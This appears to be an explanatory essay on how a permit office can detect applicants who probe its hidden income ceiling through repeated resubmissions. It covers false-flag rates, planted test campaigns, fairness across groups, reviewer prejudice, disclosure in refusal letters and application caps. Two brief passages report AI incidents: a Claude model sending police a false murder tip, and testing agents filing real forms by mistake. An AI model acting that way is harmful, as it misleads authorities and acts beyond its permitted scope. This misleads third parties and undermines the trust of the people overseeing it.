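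| Action | Cost to an honest applicant and the office | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reads the whole series | 1 | 4.8% |
| The office asks for a payslip | 2 | 9.1% |
| The office holds the application for a month | 20 | 50% |
| The office refuses the application because of the flag | 500 | 96% |

At 63% precision, MMD's flags would justify the first three actions but fall far short of justifying the fourth. Refusing all 160 flagged applicants would prevent a loss of 2,000 but impose a loss of 30,000 on the 60 honest ones.

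Asking a question costs little and also produces evidence. Suppose that 90% of honest applicants can supply a payslip that supports their figure, but only 10% of probers can. If the office asks all 160 applicants, 54 honest applicants and 10 probers will supply one, and p for that group falls to 16%. For the 6 honest applicants and 90 probers who don't, p rises to 94%, which is still below the 96% threshold for refusal. Refusing everyone in this second group would cost the six honest applicants 3,000 and prevent a loss of 1,800.

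The figure of 500 is arbitrary. An office that issues fishing licences might choose 30, which would put the bar for refusal at 60%. The order of the thresholds is more robust than their values, because being refused is nearly always worse for an honest applicant than being asked a question. The office can also refuse anyone whose income actually is above the ceiling, since that decision depends on the facts of the application and requires no suspicion.

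### Running the detector on past cases

All these calculations need error rates from the gate itself. The office can get some of them by running the detector on last year's records, without contacting anybody or changing any decision. If it uses those records to choose the threshold, it should measure the error rates on another year's records, because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to set it.

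Officials then read every flagged series. They should read the flagged files mixed with unflagged ones and without seeing the scores, because a reader who knows that a file set off an alarm is likely to find something wrong with it. They should also be free to answer "can't tell", since even a developer with full records may be unsure why its model did something. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic thought, from the transcript, that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but according to Search Engine Journal, the company said further analysis could change that view.

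The same incident is a reason to wait before labelling recent cases, because the explanation for a strange batch may come months later, if at all. The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to PJ Media, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

The permit office has enough applicants to count false flags directly, but a smaller office would get only a very rough figure. If it runs the detector on 1,000 honest applicants and sees three flags, the measured rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.87% (a 95% confidence interval). Among 19,900 honest applicants, that would mean between 12 and 174 false flags. If the detector also catches all 100 probers, its precision could be anywhere from 36% to 89%.

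Past cases are much less useful for finding out what the detector misses. PRADA would leave 18,469 applicants unflagged, 22 of them probers. If officials read 500 of those files at random, they would find 0.6 probers on average. They would most likely find none, and might conclude that the detector misses nothing.

### Planting test campaigns

To measure misses, the office has to create test campaigns. If the reviewer applies a fixed rule, staff can add invented series to a copy of the archive and work out what the office would have decided on each form. If people make the decisions, some of the test forms have to go through the real queue, and a few managers need to know about them so that nobody issues a permit to an invented person.

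Somebody who didn't build the detector should design the campaigns, and they should differ from each other. At the permit office, a reasonable set would include:

- a search that halves the range after each answer
- fourteen forms sent at once under different names
- a search that waits a month between forms
- a search in which a language model rewords every form
- a search hidden among real corrections, such as a missing survey that arrives between two changes of income

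The most useful test is probably whether the detector can find a planted prober who behaves like an honest reviser most of the time. If the detector finds 40 of 50 planted campaigns, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The office should report each type of campaign separately, since 40 out of 50 could mean that the detector found every campaign of four types and none of the fifth. The result doesn't cover types of campaign that nobody thought to plant.

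AI agents can generate test campaigns, but they may file real forms by mistake, as Anthropic's accidents show. An office that uses agents for testing should cut them off from the live internet rather than rely on instructions. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and HuffPost Greece quotes the company as saying it will keep the restriction until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

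### Comparing false flags between groups

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Suppose that 4,000 of the permit office's honest resubmitters have no lawyer or adviser, and that the 60 false flags fall like this:

| Honest resubmitters | Number | False flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a representative | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| With a representative | 15,900 | 20 | 0.13% |
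| All | 19,900 | 60 | 0.3% |

Applicants without a representative are about eight times as likely to get a false flag. A gap in this direction is plausible, since people without an adviser may have to guess what a refusal letter means and so need more attempts. Applicants who aren't native speakers may misread the letter, or use translation software that rewords the whole form each time. A disabled applicant may depend on a carer who files for several people from one account. The office should measure the false flag rate for each of these groups instead of assuming that a gap does or doesn't exist.

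The precision of a flag can also differ between groups. Suppose the detector flags all 100 probers, 10 of whom have no representative. Precision might then be 20% (10 of 50) among applicants without a representative and 82% (90 of 110) among the others. The office could justify reading the flagged files in both groups, but holding applications for a month only in the second. A false flag may also do more harm to someone without a lawyer, who might give up after an official letter that a law firm would answer quickly.

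False-flag rates are hard to estimate for small groups. If the office finds no false flags among 200 honest disabled applicants, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, five times the average. To estimate the rate more precisely, the office could combine several years of records or test the detector on invented but realistic histories based on how such applicants file. It also has to find out who belongs to each group without collecting sensitive details from everyone. It could use an optional survey or information it already holds for another purpose, such as interpreter requests.

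The best remedy for a gap is usually to find the sign that causes it. If false flags cluster among people whose refusal letters gave no clear reason, the office can stop counting changes made after such letters. It could also write clearer letters, which would reduce repeat attempts.

### Rechecking after the rules change

Error rates go out of date when the gate changes. Between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, the number of applications for NIH's R01-equivalent grants that ended without an award rose 20%, from 30,478 to 36,551, because there were more applicants and fewer awards. A detector that counted refusals, with a limit based on the 2024 figures, would have counted 20% more refusals the next year even if no researcher had behaved differently.

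At the permit office, a lower income ceiling would have a similar effect. Before the change is made, the office can estimate how many more honest applicants the detector would flag by applying the new ceiling to last year's forms. That estimate will probably be too low because it leaves out the extra forms that newly refused applicants would send.

A new form, a new refusal letter or a popular new AI assistant can also shift the rates. After any of these, the office should go back to running the detector silently until it has read a few dozen new flags. At MMD's rate of 160 a year, 40 flags take three months. If the ceiling changes every spring, the office will spend a quarter of each year without an alarm it can trust.

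## Responding to a flag without punishing honest revision

Under the rule in the previous section, a response that burdens honest applicants more needs stronger evidence. The table lists seven responses, roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | What it costs a prober | What it costs an honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what changed and why | Inventing an explanation | A few minutes of writing |
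| Have a clerk read the whole series | The pattern becomes visible | Nothing, unless the history prejudices the clerk |
| Check the altered facts | False figures stop working | Finding a document, which is hard for some people |
| Delay decisions or issue them in batches | A slower search | A later permit |
| Cap resubmissions | Finding more names to use | Possibly a permit they qualify for |
| Charge a fee | Little, compared with the value of the answer | A lot, for somebody on a low income |
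| Refuse | This permit, but not what they have learned | A permit they qualify for |

### The two permit applicants

Suppose the office flags both applicants introduced at the start. The applicant who lacked a land survey needs only the mildest response. The office asks what changed, and the applicant says the survey is now attached, as the office requested in its refusal letter. A clerk opens the survey, sees that it covers the right land, and clears the flag.

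The applicant who tried six incomes takes longer. The fourth form declares 35,000, although the office has already approved 30,000. The office should ask its question before deciding this form, because either decision would halve the range still open. The applicant may say that their pay has gone up, but one pay rise can't explain a series of 40,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 35,000 within about two months, so the office asks for a recent payslip.

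- If the payslip shows 29,000, the applicant qualifies. The office issues one permit for that income and closes the other forms.
- If it shows 38,000, the office refuses the application because the income is above the ceiling, and cancels the approvals that rested on lower figures.
- If the applicant has no payslip, the office accepts other proof, such as bank statements. It refuses for lack of proof only if nothing arrives.

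None of these outcomes requires the office to decide whether the applicant was probing.

The applicant still knows that the ceiling is between 30,000 and 40,000 and can tell others. The office can make that knowledge less useful by asking for proof from everyone who declares an income just below the ceiling. However, if it asks only those people, they can work out how close they are, so it should also ask a random sample of the other applicants.

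### Delays, caps and fees

Issuing decisions in batches slows a prober more than most honest applicants. Suppose the office decides all pending repeat applications once a month, instead of deciding each one two weeks after it arrives. A prober who responds to each decision immediately gets one answer a month, so eight forms take about eight months instead of sixteen weeks. An honest applicant whose form arrives on a random day waits half a month on average, about the same as before. Someone who corrects a typing error the day after a refusal waits nearly the full month, so the office should handle obvious slips separately. Batching is less effective against a prober with many names, who can send fourteen forms in one month and thirteen in the next.

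A cap has a worse trade-off. The table assumes that the office refuses 40% of honest applicants' later forms, that these applicants keep trying until the office approves one, and that a prober using one name halves a range of 100,000 with each form.

| Resubmissions allowed | Honest applicants cut off in a year | Range that the prober is left with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 8,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | About 3,200 | 12,500 |
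| 3 | About 1,300 | 6,250 |
| 5 | About 200 | About 1,600 |
| 7 | About 30 | About 400 |

Any cap that spares most honest applicants also lets a prober run a useful search. Even the strictest cap in the table, which would cut off 8,000 honest people, lets a prober with six names send twelve forms. The office could cap only flagged applicants, but it would still need a way to let through those who bring new evidence.

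Fees also work badly, because a fee high enough to deter probing would be more than most people on modest incomes could pay to correct a mistake. In the earlier example, an adviser with fifty clients gained 5,000 from eight forms, so the fee would have to exceed 600 per form to make the search unprofitable.

### When a reviewer knows about an earlier refusal

A clerk has to read an applicant's submissions together to recognise probing, but knowing about an earlier refusal may turn the clerk against an honest applicant. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested for this bias in reviewers of scientific papers. They recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, by offering good reviewers a place on the reviewing panel of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The participants didn't know that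 the experiment was also testing for this bias.

Each participant reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers, each with a short checklist on its first page. For a random half of the participants, the checklist included a statement that a similar conference, NeurIPS, had rejected the paper in 2019. The analysis covered 133 reviews, 65 with the statement and 68 without.

Reviewers who saw the statement scored the papers 0.78 points lower on average on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On separate five-point scales, they marked the papers down by 0.46 for quality, 0.44 for clarity and 0.36 for significance, with no clear difference for originality. Because both groups reviewed the same papers, weaker papers can't explain the gap.

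Stelmakh and colleagues call the effect small but think it could matter at a competitive conference. At ICML in 2012, papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to get in as those averaging 2.33, a gap that one reviewer can create by taking off a single point. But the experiment used novice reviewers and had only about seven reviews per paper, and its statement mentioned a rejection without saying why it happened or what the authors had changed since. An experienced clerk with the full series might react differently.

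Conferences have tried several ways of using a paper's submission history. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed since a rejection, and IJCAI required them to put the old reviews at the front of the paper. EMNLP in 2019 showed the history only to senior committee members. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organisers may want to hide this history until reviewers have formed their own opinions.

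That may not remove the influence entirely. In an earlier experiment they describe, reviewers of real grant applications gave a score and then saw random scores presented as their colleagues'. Afterwards, 47% changed their own score, all but one of them towards the scores they had seen. Grant reviewers are supposed to reach agreement, so this isn't necessarily prejudice, but it suggests that reviewers' first opinions change easily.

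A permit office can have one clerk decide on the current form without seeing the earlier ones, while another reads the whole series and chooses what to ask the applicant. If a payslip then contradicts the declared income, the deciding clerk needs to see the payslip but not the earlier forms. An office with a single clerk could at least have them write down a provisional decision before reading the earlier forms.

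### How much of the reason to give

Reasons help probers as well as honest applicants, but the office has some choice between a bare refusal and full disclosure:

| The refusal letter | What an honest applicant can do | What a prober learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | Guess | That something failed |
| Names income as the reason and asks for proof if the figure is wrong | Correct the income or stop | That this income is too high |
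| Gives the ceiling of 32,000 | Work out whether a correction would help | The ceiling |

The letter that names income but not the ceiling is a reasonable compromise, but it still disadvantages honest people. Someone who declared 33,000 and forgot a 1,500 deduction can't tell whether claiming it is worth the trouble.

The law often rules out a bare refusal. A US lender that turns down an application for credit must send an *adverse-action notice*, which either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards is not enough. But the lender may say that income was insufficient for the amount requested without saying how much would have been enough, which is close to the compromise above.

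When a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The court suggested that it might be enough for the company to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. That would help an honest applicant, but it is also what a prober wants to know. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interests against the applicant's.

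An office that checks incomes against documents risks little by publishing its income ceiling. Secrecy is easier to defend for criteria the office cannot verify.

NIH, the US funder of medical research, is considering a different compromise that would make overall scores less precise but keep the detailed feedback. *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes replacing the overall score and percentile with only an indication of whether the application was in the top quarter, the next quarter, or the half that the panel normally doesn't discuss. Applicants would still receive the written critiques and the individual reviewers' scores on each criterion.

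The three categories convey 1.5 bits of information on average, compared with up to 3.8 bits for a whole-number percentile given only to the top half. NIH's stated reasons, which are unrelated to probing, are that overall scores are imprecise and receive too much weight in funding decisions.

Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that the middle category would not distinguish an application that just missed funding from one that needs a complete redesign. AIBS (2026), a US scientific society, also opposes the change. The critiques would partly address Marcum's objection by listing an application's weaknesses, but researchers would not have the score to help them decide whether to try again.

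### What an office could borrow from contest leaderboards

Organisers of machine-learning contests have a similar problem. Entrants predict the hidden answers to a set of test questions, and a public leaderboard shows how well each entry did on some of them. Someone who enters repeatedly and watches the score can work out some of the hidden answers and climb the leaderboard without a better method.

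Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed publishing a new score only when it is clearly better:

1. Keep the lowest error rate published so far for each entrant.
2. Compute the error rate of the new entry.
3. If it beats the published rate by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, publish the old rate again.

If the published error rate is 0.30 and the margin is 0.01, an entry with an error rate of 0.295 gets 0.30 again, while one with 0.284 gets 0.28. An error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by 0.01 only about 100 times, so an entrant sees at most about 100 new scores, even after a million entries.

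Blum and Hardt measured accuracy by the gap between the published score and the true error rate of the entrant's best entry. With k entries and n hidden answers, they proved that under the Ladder this gap is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, which publishes every score almost exactly, an attacker can make the gap between reported and true performance grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of hidden answers. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 10 entries to 1,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder algorithm's limit on that gap by only about 13%.

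Blum and Hardt then attacked both an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder. They submitted random answers, kept the entries that happened to score better than chance and combined them by majority vote. On new questions the combined entry was no better than guessing, but the ordinary leaderboard showed a much lower error rate. The Ladder's score stayed close to the true error rate, even after they adapted the attack to it.

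They also used the Ladder to recalculate the results of a real contest with 1,785 usable entries, and got nearly the same ranking. Few scores in that contest were inflated, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to ordinary entrants.

The simplest version assumes each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that tracks each rank on the leaderboard instead of each entrant, so it doesn't need this assumption.

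A permit office has to decide a corrected form rather than repeat an old refusal, but it could repeat an approval. Once an applicant has a permit, the office would answer further forms for it by confirming the approval and asking for evidence of a change in circumstances. In the six-form search, the office approved the second form, at 20,000. Under this rule, the remaining four would have revealed nothing, and the applicant would have known only that the ceiling was between 20,000 and 40,000, instead of narrowing it to a range of 1,500. Most honest applicants would never notice the rule because they stop after an approval. A builder who has permission for two storeys and wants a third would send the new plans as evidence.

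A prober could adapt by starting high and coming down in small steps. Going from 40,000 down to a ceiling of 32,000 in steps of 500 takes 17 forms, and the office refuses the first 16. Simple counting rules are good at catching long runs of refusals. The prober could also change names after each approval, so the office would still have to link the forms.

### Why false answers are unsuitable

Some researchers have suggested protecting machine-learning models from copying by deliberately giving wrong answers to suspicious queries. Wrong answers slow a search, and a company may accept occasionally giving an honest customer a bad prediction.

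At a public office, the answer is the decision, so a false answer would either deny a permit to somebody who qualifies or grant one to somebody who doesn't. With the most accurate detector in the previous section's comparison, 60 of the 160 people who received false answers each year would be honest. Giving a false reason for a correct decision isn't much better, because an applicant might pay for a new survey when the old one was fine. On appeal, the office would have to defend a reason it knew was false. Once applicants heard about the practice, they would also have less reason to trust genuine letters.

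### Caps and disclosure rules for everyone

Some rules apply to all submitters, so they don't need a detector. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH (2025) limited each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year, including resubmissions. NIH said AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in one round, which strained its review process. It expected the cap to affect relatively few people, because few investigators averaged more than six applications a year.

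A cap also needs a clear counting rule. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, UCSF's advice to its staff, explains that the limit is based on NIH's advisory council rounds, so the submission date alone doesn't determine which year an application counts towards.

The per-person cap hasn't prevented record numbers of applications. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), more than 35,000 applications were under review for the January 2027 round even before the small-business deadlines, compared with the previous record of 33,640 for May 2026. The number might have been higher without the cap, but a limit on each person can't stop the total from rising when more people apply.

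The volume of applications also reduces the feedback applicants receive. Most panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of the usual half or so, and bullet points will replace the written summary of the discussion, though applicants will still get three full critiques. Overload can therefore deprive honest revisers of useful feedback even when nobody is trying to hinder probers.

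NIH's cap has a big advantage over a permit office's cap as a defence against probing, because investigators apply through an institution under an established professional identity and would find it difficult to invent a second one.

Requiring submitters to disclose earlier decisions is less restrictive. The proposal for medical research mentioned at the start began with a 1998 report by a government inspector, who had heard of "a few situations" in which researchers switched to another ethics board after an unfavourable review. The inspector was concerned that the second board wouldn't know what had worried the first. As FDA stressed in 2002, the inspector did not object to researchers seeking a second opinion.

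The agency saw from the beginning that a badly reasoned decision by one board could push the next into a "defensive" approval or rejection, much like the prejudice that Stelmakh and colleagues later measured. It also doubted that it could enforce the rule, since it might never hear about the earlier review.

Of the 55 comments FDA received, most reported little or no first-hand knowledge of such switching and did not consider it a significant problem. Many worried about delays and the work of exchanging information between boards. Another federal office that oversees research ethics also had no reason to think the practice was common. FDA therefore concluded in 2006 that switching either didn't occur or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule. This evidence is weak because the boards didn't know about each other's refusals.

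Disclosure would be easier at a permit office that keeps its own records. The form could ask whether the applicant has applied before, under what name, and what has changed. Honest applicants could answer in a minute, and their answers would help clerks link related applications. A prober would have to reveal the earlier applications or make a false statement, and a false statement is much easier to prove than an intention to probe.

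### Surges in demand that officials attribute to AI

Offices may introduce caps and fees for reasons unrelated to probing. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which requests to a public service grew in volume or complexity and someone attributed the change to AI. In one of them, German social courts recorded 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and some letters ran to over 4,000 pages.

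To find the cases, a language model searched for candidates in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, housing and justice. It proposed 2,288 services. Further rounds of automated research and human review kept only cases that met three conditions:

- There was a plausible way for AI to make requests to the service cheaper, such as by writing complaints.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
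- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Officials made the attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources made it in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the main mechanism was easily produced text that people submitted by hand.

The data can't show that AI caused the surges. Demand also depends on policy and the economy, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Only 25 cases have figures over time. The search collected only positive cases, so there is no comparison with services where AI use grew and demand didn't. Officials can recognise AI-written prose more easily than an AI-completed tick-box form, which may explain why most of the cases involve text. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits and think they probably missed many cases because they required a public attribution.

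In 14 of the 84 cases, governments responded by making it harder to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some IP addresses from a public consultation. Measures like these need little preparation, and past surges suggest they reduce demand. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well they worked in the new cases.

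But obstacles most deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, including many the service exists to help. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many places. Measures that avoid this problem, such as redesigning the service around verified digital identities, can take years, so an office that waits until a surge has begun may have only fees and limits to choose from.

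A narrower Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request. A permit office worried about advisers who probe for many clients could seek a similar rule, which would remove the adviser's profit without charging any applicant.

Verifying identity would also help against probing, because a prober couldn't just invent names. But everyone would have to prove who they are, and people without the right documents could lose access.

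### Human decisions, appeals and expiry

A person should make any decision to delay or refuse an application after a flag. European law often requires human review to be available for automated decisions, but a clerk who approves whatever the software suggests adds no protection. Mixing unflagged files with the flagged ones, as in the test on past cases, can also reveal whether a clerk is relying more on the flag than on the contents of the file.

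The office should tell the applicant enough to respond. For example, a letter could list the four different incomes the office received for one permit and ask for proof of the correct figure. It doesn't need to reveal how the detector weighs each sign. An appeal should go to somebody who took no part in the original decision. That person should rule separately on the permit and the flag, because an applicant who was probing may still qualify, and a false flag may need to be removed even when the permit is denied.

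Successful appeals help the office find mistakes in its detector, but a low number of appeals doesn't mean the detector is accurate, because people without an adviser may give up instead of appealing. The office should therefore also review a sample of flags that nobody challenged.

Flags should also expire. If the office flags 60 honest people a year and never removes a flag, 300 will carry one after five years. If flags last six months, about 30 will carry one at any time. The office also keeps the full text of old forms for only six months, so after that a clerk could no longer check whether the flag was justified. The office should remove a flag sooner if the applicant clears up the discrepancy or the ceiling changes.

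An expired or overturned flag should not count as evidence the next time the same person applies. The office should also remove the flag from anyone who received it because of a link to that person, such as a relative at the same address or another client of the same law firm.
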